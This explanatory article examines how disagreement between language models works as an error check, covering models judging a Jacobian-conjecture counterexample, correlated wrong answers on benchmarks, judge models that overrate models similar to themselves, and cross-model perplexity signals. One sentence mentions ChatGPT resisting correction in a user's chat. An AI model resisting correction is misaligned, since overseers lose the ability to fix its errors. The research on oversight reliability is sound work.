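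Checking the determinant at enough well-chosen points would prove that it is constant. Once x is set to 1, the determinant has degree at most 6 in y and 2 in z, so if it equals −2 at all 21 combinations of seven values of y and three values of z, it equals −2 everywhere. DeepSeek was therefore right to be cautious about having checked only some points, unless it had checked a set like this.

### Where a denial goes wrong

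In reply to the cat prompt, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra accepted that the map sends different points to the same place but called the claim about the determinant false. It also described the map as cubic, although its degree is seven. The calculation above shows that the model must have made its mistake in computing the determinant, either in one of the nine derivatives or in combining them.

A small mistake is enough to produce this verdict. Suppose someone differentiates 3x(1 + xy)²z with respect to x and forgets that the bracket also contains x. (This slip is an illustration and doesn't come from any model's reply.) The entry for f₂ in the first column then loses the term 6xy(1 + xy)z. At (1, 1, 1), the correct matrix has the rows

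- 25, 53, 8
- 54, 64, 12
- −7, −3, −1

and its determinant is −2. The slip turns 54 into 42, and the determinant becomes −350. Someone who trusted the faulty derivative would conclude that the determinant varies and that the counterexample fails. At the three points in Woolf's prompt, the same faulty derivative happens to give −2 every time, so testing only those points would not reveal the slip.

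If a model denies that the determinant is constant, the user can also ask it for a point where the determinant isn't −2. Such a point must exist if the determinant varies. The user then only has to compute the determinant from the nine entries of the Jacobian matrix at that point, which is much easier than checking a page of algebra. This method can't confirm that the determinant is constant, because no single point can establish that.

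### What the disagreement was worth

A user who asked two models and got conflicting answers would have known that one was wrong, but whether the answers conflicted depended on which models the user chose. Of the 66 pairs among the 12 models that gave a verdict, 35 disagreed, 21 agreed on the right answer and 10 agreed on the wrong one. If a user's first model had denied the counterexample, a second picked at random from the other 11 would have had a 36% chance of making the same error.

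Counting all the votes would not have helped much. If 12 models decided by tossing a coin, at least seven would confirm the counterexample 39% of the time. If each model instead has a 60% chance of being right, whether the claim is true or false, and their errors are independent, the five denials cancel five of the seven confirmations. The other two multiply the odds that the counterexample is correct by (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25. If the models tend to make the same errors, the vote is even weaker evidence.

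Odds of 2.25 to 1 are also far too weak to support such an improbable claim. Before the announcement, a sensible reader would have thought it very unlikely that a stranger's message contained a counterexample to a conjecture that had been open for 87 years. If the chance was one in a million, the vote would have raised it to a little over two in a million. The calculation settles the matter whoever sent the message, and a computer algebra system can do it, so no one has to trust a language model.

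The models also differed widely in strength, from flagships such as GPT-5.6 Sol to models built to be small or fast, such as North Mini Code and Laguna XS 2.1. Giving the stronger models more weight would probably have improved the vote here. But Woolf sent each prompt to each model only once, and two of the five denials seem to have disappeared when he changed the wording. The table of verdicts is therefore weak evidence of which models are better at checking mathematics.

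The test also didn't include a false claim to catch models that approve everything. Replacing 2x with x + x³ in f₃ would provide one. The three points still go to (−1/4, 0, 0), because 2x and x + x³ are equal when x is 0, 1 or −1. But the determinant is no longer constant, since it is −1 at (0, 0, 0) and −4 at (1, 0, 0). A model that checks the determinant should accept the original map and reject the altered one.

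Nobody had shown the five models that denied the counterexample where they went wrong, so, unlike ChatGPT in Karagila's chat, they were not resisting correction. To test them for resistance, someone would have to reply to each denial with the calculation, or point out the mistaken derivative, and check whether the model still answers that the determinant varies.

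## Wrong answers that models share: hundreds of models on multiple-choice exams

Engineers used disagreement between programs as a warning long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams separately write software for the same task, and a computer runs all the versions and compares their outputs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. On railways near Gothenburg, Sweden, signals turned red when two programs gave different outputs. Comparing outputs can't catch an error that all the versions make.

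*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs, one each, for a simple anti-missile system that checks 15 conditions on a set of radar points and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted program.

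Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two tests, eight programs failed together. One shared fault concerned three points on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the angle between the other two is 0° if they lie on the same side and 180° if they lie on opposite sides, and more than one student forgot the second case. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was clear and the students had overlooked the same thing.

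*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with language models that write and run code. From 69 combinations of software, model and programming language came 48 programs that passed the first 200 tests. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13.

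Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131 per million, when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible group of three programs. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few unusually bad programs. The largest number of failures fell from 10,469 to 419, but 32% of groups still had failures, compared with 44% of single programs, because a vote can't remove a fault that two of the three programs share.

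### Agreement when both models are wrong

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) made the largest measurement of this kind for language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards. They took the questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models had chosen the same wrong option. This leaves out the questions that both got right, on which accurate models agree automatically.

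| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option, average | Same wrong option by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0% | 33.3% |

Chance here means each model picks at random among the wrong options. Helm's questions have four options, so the probability of a match is one in three. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm matched more often than chance. The most extreme pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3. Both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, and they chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of them. The researchers knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

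Kim and colleagues used linear regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to the matching rate when the others stay the same. On Hugging Face, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same base architecture added 7.6. On Helm, having the same developer added 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. For two Helm models from different developers, the predicted rate is 52% if both are one standard deviation below average in accuracy, 60% if both are average, and 74% if both are one standard deviation above. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures are 39%, 40% and 45%.

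Picking a checking model from another company therefore only partly avoids shared errors, and two strong models may share more of their wrong answers than two weak ones. These results are for models from early 2025 and before.

### How many errors disagreement catches

A user also needs to know how often both models are wrong, which the matching rate doesn't show. For example, two models might each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly and give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, but these figures don't show how many questions both got wrong.

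Suppose two models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and their errors are independent. The second model is then wrong on 20% of the first model's 200 errors, so both are wrong on 40 questions. They give the same wrong answer on 24 of these and different answers on 16. The second model is right on the other 160, so disagreement flags 160 + 16 = 176 of the first model's 200 errors, or 88%. Both models are right on 1,000 − 200 − 200 + 40 = 640 questions, so they agree on 640 + 24 = 664, of which 24 (3.6%) are wrong.

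Now suppose that the two models have the same individual accuracy but are both wrong on 120 questions (12%). They give the same wrong answer on 72 of these and different wrong answers on 48. The second model is right on only 80 of the first model's 200 errors, so disagreement flags 80 + 48 = 128 of them, or 64%. Both models are right on 1,000 − 200 − 200 + 120 = 720 questions, so they agree on 720 + 72 = 792. An agreed answer is now wrong 9.1% of the time (72 of 792).

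In general, if each model is wrong with probability e, both are wrong with probability b, and their wrong answers match with probability m, then

errors flagged = 1 − bm/e

agreed answers that are wrong = bm / (1 − 2e + b + bm).

The following table varies b and m separately, with e = 0.2.

| Both wrong | Wrong answers match | Errors flagged | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1 in 3 | 93% | 2.0% |
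| 4% | 60% | 88% | 3.6% |
| 12% | 1 in 3 | 80% | 5.3% |
| 12% | 60% | 64% | 9.1% |

When their errors are correlated, the two models disagree on 208 questions instead of 336, and false alarms fall from 160 to 80. They also miss three times as many errors, but the user can't see that, and the drop in warnings makes the pair seem more reliable.

Kim and colleagues don't report how often two models are wrong together, but three of their regressions allow a rough estimate. For two Helm models of average accuracy from different developers, they predict the same answer on 69.0% of all questions, on 24.0% of those that at least one model misses, and on 60.2% of those that both miss. If R is the share of questions that both get right, then

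R + 0.240(1 − R) = 0.690,

so R is about 0.59. The models give the same wrong answer on the remaining 10% or so of all questions, which means that both are wrong on about 16%. Each is wrong on about 29%, so independent errors would have coincided on only about 8%. With these figures, disagreement would flag about two thirds of the first model's errors, and an agreed answer would be wrong about 14% of the time. The estimate combines averages over many different pairs, so any particular pair could do much better or worse.

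### A measure that includes both effects

In the two worked cases, Kim's measure is the same, 60%, although the second pair is a much worse check. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that reflects both how often errors coincide and how often they match. They call it Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

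κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns to the options. The term c_exp is the same figure for two independent models of equal accuracy. With k options and accuracies a₁ and a₂, it is

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1).

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. The score uses probabilities so that two models aren't treated as opposites when one gives an option 51% and the other 49%.

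With four options and every answer treated as certain, c_exp in the worked example is 0.64 + 0.04/3 = 0.653. The pair whose errors coincide on 4% of questions agrees 66.4% of the time and scores 0.03, while the pair whose errors coincide on 12% agrees 79.2% of the time and scores 0.40.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate models were more similar by this measure. That supports Kim's finding, but both teams used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard, so the two results aren't independent.

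### Why a judge overrates weaker models

Shared errors also distort the results when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key, so another model's score was the rate at which the two agreed.

Suppose the judge is right on 90 of 100 questions and a weaker model on 60, and the weaker model is scored by how often it agrees with the judge. If both are wrong on nine questions, both are right on 59. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, they also agree on an average of 5.4 wrong answers, so the weaker model scores 64.4%, which is 4.4 points too high. The inflation comes from the overlap between their errors. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on only four questions and right on 54, and with the same match rate the score would be 54 + 2.4 = 56.4%, which is too low.

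Swapping the roles doesn't change how often the models agree. If the weaker model is the judge, the stronger one also scores 64.4%, instead of its true 90%, because the judge marks correct answers wrong on questions it gets wrong itself. Kim's team found this pattern on both leaderboards. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer, and underrated more accurate ones.

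A judge that reads the answer instead of comparing it with its own seems to have a similar bias. Goel and colleagues had nine models decide, without an answer key, whether other models' written answers were right. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though the smaller Qwen was right less often on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% versus 51%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and this held after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The study shows a correlation, and the researchers note that they couldn't make a model less similar without also changing its abilities. Part of the effect could come from judges favoring answers written in a style like their own.

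### What more votes add

Adding more models helps less than the number of votes suggests. Suppose N models are each right with probability p, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means that they are independent and 1 that the models always fail together. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes as

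p(1 − p)/N × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0, the variance shrinks towards zero as N grows. The share of correct votes then settles near p, and the majority is almost certain to be right if p is above one half. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below p(1 − p)ρ, however many models vote. The same variance would come from a smaller number of independent votes,

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In the worked example with errors coinciding on 12% of questions, ρ is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.5, so the two models count as 1.3 independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten models acting as judges. By the formula, those ten count as 10/2.89, or about 3.5 votes, and no number of judges with that correlation would count as more than 1/0.21, or 4.8. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges,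 including those from different companies. According to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine counted as about 2.2 votes and did not meaningfully outperform its best member. Giving better judges more weight closed at most 11% of the gap between this panel and one with independent judges.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared the gain from voting among programs with the gain that would be possible if the programs failed independently. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs from different models raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the possible gain. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible gain.

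*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, October 2026) shows the same limit with more recent models. The benchmark tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 90.5%, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

That 87% isn't directly comparable with Kim's 60%. It seems to be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, whereas Kim's team counted matching pairs of models. If ten models fail, with eight choosing the same option and the other two each choosing a different one, the first method gives 80% and the second gives 62% (28 of 45 pairs). The description also doesn't specify whether the average includes questions that only one model missed, for which the figure would always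 be 100%.

The 15 models averaged 74.6%, and the majority vote beat all except four of them. A user choosing a model at random would have gained almost ten points by taking the vote instead. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help, which is true for someone who already knows which model is best. The vote was still less accurate than it would have been with 15 independent models of the same accuracies, which would have produced a correct majority about 98% of the time.

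The researchers also point out that for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, and they infer that the models collectively know the answers. The figure is weak evidence for this, because random guessing can produce one just as high. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one of them would be right on about 1 − 0.75¹⁵ = 98.7% of questions.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for different leading models of 2026 on hard mathematics. The closest evidence concerns repeated attempts by one model. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which describes an entry in a mathematics competition for AI systems, notes that eight attempts are worth only 2.6 independent votes if their errors have a correlation of 0.3. The paper reports that giving each attempt a different strategy, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, fails as a remedy.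 The errors of the three Llama models in *Feedback Friction* overlapped on the AIME competition, but these models came from one developer and are now old.

### Hard questions, tempting options and wrong answer keys

Models can fail together without having learned the same mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) treats agreement between models as having two separate causes. Shared difficulty makes models fail on the same questions, and a shared "attractor" makes them choose the same wrong answer. Either cause can come from the exam itself rather than from what the models learned.

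Difficulty alone can produce the worse of the two worked cases. Suppose two thirds of the questions are so easy that both models get them all right, and each model independently misses 60% of the rest. Each is then wrong on 20% of all questions, and both are wrong on 1/3 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 12%. Difficulty is a less convincing explanation for why stronger models are more alike, because Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions.

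Tempting options can explain much of the matching. The chance figure of one in three assumes that all three wrong options are equally attractive, but people who write exams try to include plausible mistakes. If one wrong option attracts 75% of the errors and the other two attract 12.5% each, independent errors will match

0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59%

of the time, almost exactly the Helm average. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike, and that accurate models may prefer those closer to the truth. In the Colombian exam, models regularly missed questions whose answer was "none of the above" or "both", because they chose a specific option that looked right. Removing the options doesn't always remove the temptation, since models also shared a wrong answer to the Alice puzzle, which has no list of options.

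When two models make the same error, comparing their answers doesn't reveal it, whether the cause lies in the question or in the training. A second model with different training may avoid a misconception that comes from the first model's training data, but it is less likely to avoid an error caused by a question that also misleads people.

If the answer key is wrong, the models' shared "error" may be correct. Wrong keys would also make accurate models look more alike. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, and two strong models give the true answer to all 30. If both also fail on 30 other questions and match on ten of them, the number expected by chance, their matching rate is 40 out of 60, or 67%. Two weaker models might both fail on 300 other questions and match on 100. Even if they also gave the true answer to all 30 miskeyed questions, their rate would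 be only 130 out of 330, or 39%. The strong models would seem much more likely to share misconceptions, although both pairs matched on their real errors only as often as expected by chance.

How much this contributes to Kim's results is unknown, but exams can contain many errors, including in mathematics. According to *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the 350 problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of the problems and removed 12.

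Manrique and colleagues looked at the ten questions that their models most often got wrong. Two referred to a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, one concerned a disputed legal doctrine, and one contained an option that read "thirty percent (10%)". These defects explain some of the shared failures, but not why the vote scored lower than the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At most one of the 15 models was right on each of the ten questions, so the vote was wrong on all of them. Without these ten questions, the vote's score would rise to about 87%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro would still score at least 92%.

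## Disagreement as an error detector: the cross-model perplexity experiments

Before consulting a second model, a user can ask the first one again. If the answer changes, it may be wrong, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer every time.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often models repeat the same error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question, they took the model's most probable answer and sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers were wrong and had the same meaning. Larger models made far fewer of the errors that varied between attempts, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so they made up a larger share of the total.

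### How researchers score a warning signal

The usual measure is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers score 1.1, 1.3 and 2.0, and two wrong answers score 1.8 and 4.0. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 1.8 against 2.0, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A signal no better than chance gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. Below 0.5, right answers tend to get higher warning scores than wrong ones.

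Tan and colleagues used this measure to test semantic entropy, which is zero when all of a model's sampled answers agree. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between attempts, depending on the model and the questions, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors. Much of this drop follows from the definition, since semantic entropy measures variation and can hardly detect errors selected because they don't vary. But other signals from the same model also got worse. The AUROC fell from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63 for the average probability of the answer's tokens, and from 0.67–0.85 to 0.53–0.75 for the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be true.

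Drawing more samples from the same model doesn't correct the wrong answers it favours. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, derived a bound on voting among repeated attempts by one model. If the model favours the same wrong answer on 5% of questions and the right answer on the rest, the majority's error rate approaches 5% as the number of attempts grows.

A second model often doesn't repeat these errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This is far below the rates of shared wrong answers on multiple-choice exams, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because Tan's team counted a match only if the second model also repeated the error in its own samples, and the second model was much larger than the first.

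To remedy this, they trained a classifier on the internal activations of a second model as it read the first model's answer. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, a classifier that used only Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding Llama 3.2 3B's activations raised it to 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B's raised it to 0.879. The method requires answers marked right or wrong and access to both models' internal activations.

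### Perplexity and entropy under a second model

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, proposed two signals that need no marked answers and no training. The checking model writes nothing. It reads the question x and the finished answer in a single pass, and the software records the probability p that the checking model gave to each token of the answer, y₁ to y_T, given everything before it. Cross-model perplexity is

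CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the checking model gives to the answer's tokens. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, the answering model writes 398, and each digit is a token. The checking model might give the 3 a probability of 0.02, the 9 a probability of 0.5 once it has read the 3, and the 8 a probability of 0.8. The product is 0.008, its cube root is 0.2, and the perplexity is 5. If the answer were 408 and every digit had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11. A high perplexity means the checking model would have been unlikely to write the answer it was given.

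Cross-model entropy comes from the same pass but looks at every token v that the checking model could have written at each position:

CME = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Entropy measures how undecided the checking model is, regardless of which token the answer contains. Suppose the answer is 398, and the checking model gives 4 a probability of 0.98 as the first digit and 3 a probability of 0.02. The entropy at that position is only 0.10 nats, even though the model strongly expected a 4. If the checking model can't do the multiplication and spreads its probability evenly over ten digits, the entropy is 2.30 nats whether the digit is right or wrong. Perplexity therefore suits cases where the checking model is more accurate, and entropy can show that a question is hard for the checking model too.

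### Seven small models on four tests

Gorbett and Jana used seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters: two Qwen2.5 models, two Llama 3 models, Gemma 3 270M, Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. They combined these into 15 pairs (14 on one test). In each pair, the checking model was at least as accurate as the answering model. The questions came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, from TriviaQA with and without a text containing the answer, and from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. They used up to 2,000 from each.

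For comparison, they computed the same two quantities from the answering model's own probabilities. The table gives the average AUROC over all pairs.

| Test | Own entropy | Own perplexity | Cross-model perplexity | Cross-model entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with text | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, without text | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
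| GSM8K | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Cross-model perplexity improved substantially on the answering model's own entropy on MMLU, beating it in 12 of the 15 pairs. The difference was clearest when Qwen2.5-7B checked OLMo's answers. OLMo's own entropy scored 0.503, no better than guessing, while perplexity under Qwen scored 0.896. On TriviaQA the second model added little or nothing, and without the text the answering model's own entropy was the best of the four signals.

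The researchers also split the questions by which of the two models had answered correctly. In their MMLU example, average perplexity was about nine times as high when only the answering model was wrong as in the other three cases, compared with about three times as high in the word problems. Perplexity in the MMLU example did not rise in the same way when both models were wrong, so it misses shared errors just as comparing answers does.

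### Three ways to check a word problem

Gorbett and Jana compared their signals with other checks for model pairs whose accuracy differed by more than five percentage points, including all the GSM8K pairs.

| Check | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Compare separately produced answers | 0.756 | 0.898 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.623 |
| Ask the checking model whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.603 |
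| Semantic entropy of ten answers from the answering model | 0.611 | 0.728 |

On word problems, the best check by far was to have the checking model solve the question itself, partly because perplexity averages over the whole solution. If a solution has 200 tokens and each has a probability of 0.9, its perplexity is 1.11. Lowering one token's probability to 0.001, as a wrong number might do, raises the perplexity only to 1.15. A correct solution in less familiar wording, with a probability of 0.85 for every token, would have a perplexity of 1.18 and look worse than the faulty one.

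But averaging can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers computed perplexity on eight of the pairs for only the digits of the final answer, the average AUROC fell from 0.663 to 0.618. The checking model had still read the faulty working before it reached those digits, which made the wrong total a likely continuation.

Asking the checking model directly whether an answer was right worked poorly, but the test didn't let the model reason first. The software just took the probability that its next token would be "Yes". The result is also unstable. Eight of the 15 pairs averaged 0.625 in the main comparison but 0.463 in a separate experiment, and Gorbett and Jana don't explain the difference. Neither figure predicts how well a current reasoning model would judge a solution after working through it.

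Measuring perplexity takes less computation than generating a second solution. A model can read a long solution in one pass, but it has to write its own one token at a time, which the researchers say takes 10 to 100 times as much computation. This advantage nearly disappears on MMLU, because the answer is a single letter and writing it takes about as much computation as reading it. Comparing the models' letters also detected errors slightly better than perplexity did. Perplexity saves the most computation on long solutions, but it detected errors least well on them.

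### A score below chance

The worst result for cross-model perplexity was an AUROC of 0.421, when Qwen2.5-7B checked Mistral's answers on TriviaQA with the text provided. Qwen was right on 65% of these questions and Mistral on 64%. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the signal fails when the two models have similar gaps in their knowledge or nearly the same accuracy.

The other results partly support them. In five of the pairs, the two models were within three points of each other in accuracy, and those pairs scored from 0.42 to 0.62, each below the average for its test. The researchers also report that on MMLU the difference in accuracy was almost unrelated to the score, with a correlation of 0.12. That figure leaves out the two MMLU pairs with almost equal accuracy. Including them raises it to about 0.32, which is still compatible with chance for 15 pairs.

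But two equally accurate models can fail on different questions, and even complete overlap would normally bring the AUROC down only to about 0.5. A score of 0.42 means that Qwen usually gave Mistral's right answers lower probabilities than its wrong ones. Qwen's entropy from the same pass scored 0.766, so its output did contain useful information about these answers. Two other results also suggest that the problem is perplexity itself. When Qwen checked OLMo on the same test, perplexity scored only 0.466, although Qwen was 13 points more accurate. And Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored 0.301, compared with 0.847 for its entropy.

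Wording is a likely cause, and the researchers list it among the method's weaknesses. If Qwen assigns a high probability to "JFK" and Mistral writes "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", Qwen may give the first token a very low probability even though the answer is right. A short wrong answer in the expected form can score better. Wording affects entropy less because entropy doesn't depend directly on which words the answering model used. Nobody has tested whether this accounts for the 0.42, but it would explain why the two signals differ so much on the same answers.

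### When the checking model is simply better

Gorbett and Jana call cross-model disagreement a reliable signal of correctness. The best evidence for this is the AUROC of 0.898 for comparing answers on word problems, but every checking model was more accurate than the model it checked, by 6.5 to 85 points. The AUROC was at least 0.916 when the checking model solved at least 84% of the problems, and ranged from 0.737 to 0.910 when it solved fewer. A user who has the better model's answer could just use it, so it is unclear what the comparison adds.

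The reported figures allow an estimate. A flag from comparing two answers is either on or off, and in that case

AUROC = (1 + share of errors flagged − share of right answers flagged) / 2.

Two right answers to a word problem are the same number, so they agree. The AUROC and the two models' accuracies therefore limit how their answers can overlap. The table gives the possible ranges for two models, each paired with Qwen2.5-7B, which solved 90% of the problems. The ranges cover every overlap that fits the rounded figures.

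| | Llama 3.2 1B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Own accuracy | 37% | 84% |
| AUROC for this model's errors, as reported | 0.985 | 0.916 |
| Problems on which it disagrees with Qwen | 61–64% | 13–24% |
| Qwen right when they disagree | 84–87% | 45–62% |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0–5% | 1–3% |
| AUROC for Qwen's errors | 0.61–0.70 | 0.83–0.87 |

Disagreement with Qwen detects the small Llama's errors almost perfectly, but using Qwen's answers throughout would raise accuracy from 37% to 90% without any error detection. The remaining problem is to find Qwen's own errors, and disagreement with Llama is a poor way to do that because Qwen is usually right when the two disagree.

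OLMo is much more useful, even though the reported AUROC is lower. When the two models agree, the error rate falls from Qwen's 10% to between 1% and 3%. When they disagree, Qwen is right only about half the time, so a person can concentrate on those problems. An average AUROC for the weaker model's errors doesn't show this, because pairing a poor model with a good one raises it.

Gorbett and Jana also tested whether perplexity could be used to decide when the stronger model should answer. The stronger model reads every answer from the weaker one and writes its own only when the perplexity is high. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that this recovers, averaged over every possible number of questions passed to the stronger model. Perplexity scored 0.803 on MMLU and 0.628 on GSM8K. The paper gives random selection a score of zero, but by its formula random selection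 scores 0.5, so the gain on GSM8K is small.

### Groups of models

Using more models can make the warning more informative without requiring more answers. In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of five. The models came from five developers and had 7 to 9 billion parameters. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says the team also tried more complex ways of forming a group, but that taking models from different companies worked best.

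They first measure how much the answering model's own answers differ in meaning, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. They then measure how much its answers differ from those of the whole group, which gives the total uncertainty. Subtracting the aleatoric uncertainty from the total gives the epistemic uncertainty, meaning doubt about whether this was the right model to ask.

Suppose the correct answer is 408, but one model in a group of five always answers 398 while the other four always answer 408. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The model's own uncertainty is 0 because it always gives the same answer. It agrees with only one of the five models, itself, so its total uncertainty is 0.8, all of it epistemic. If two of the other models also answered 398, the total would fall to 0.4. If the model answered 408 and the other four answered 398, its total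 uncertainty would again be 0.8, even though it was right.

Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than the model's own uncertainty on all ten tasks. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from several documents, and 0.13 on translation from German. On short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is still close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

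Total uncertainty gave a small gain on GSM8K. It did better than the model's own uncertainty when averaged over all possible cut-offs, but when the researchers discarded the most uncertain fifth of the answers, accuracy on the rest was 54.2% with total uncertainty and 54.8% with the model's own. The measure compares whole responses, and two correct solutions to a word problem can differ in every sentence. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement worked best where models gave similar answers when right and different answers when wrong. It worked worst where each model was good at different questions, because the other models then contradicted the one that was right.

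Till, Smeaton and colleagues (2025), in *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations*, compared only final answers, which avoided the problem of differences in wording. They drew about 40 answers to each question, either all from one model or split evenly among a team of models. They took the most common answer and used the spread of answers as a warning of hallucination. They tested 15 models, with 6 to 141 billion parameters, on 11 tasks, including GSM8K.

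Across 586 teams of strong models with similar ability, accuracy was on average 1.3% higher and AUROC 1.8% higher, in relative terms, than when all 40 answers came from the team's best member. Compared with the middle-ranking member, accuracy was 3.7% higher and AUROC 5.6% higher. As with the vote on the Colombian law exam, a team mainly helps users who don't know which model is best. The teams all draw on the same 15 models and the same questions, so they are far from 586 independent tests.

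When Till and colleagues grouped models only by similar ability, including weak ones, 68% of the teams had a higher AUROC than their best member, compared with 92% of the strong teams. Weak models more often disagreed with correct answers, which falsely raised the warning signal. The researchers also note that several models that share a mistake can outvote the only one that knows an obscure subject.

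Stronger teams of models gained more reliably, although Goel et al. had found that stronger models make more similar errors. Till attributes this to strong models also repeating their own errors more consistently, which leaves more errors for other models to catch. Tan's results on larger models fit this explanation.

### False alarms and the work of reviewing them

When two models answer the same questions, a false alarm is a question that only the checking model gets wrong, and an exposed error is one that only the answering model gets wrong. The difference between the two counts equals the difference between the models' scores. If each model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, there are as many exposed errors as false alarms. If the checking model gets only 900 right, there are 50 more false alarms than exposed errors.

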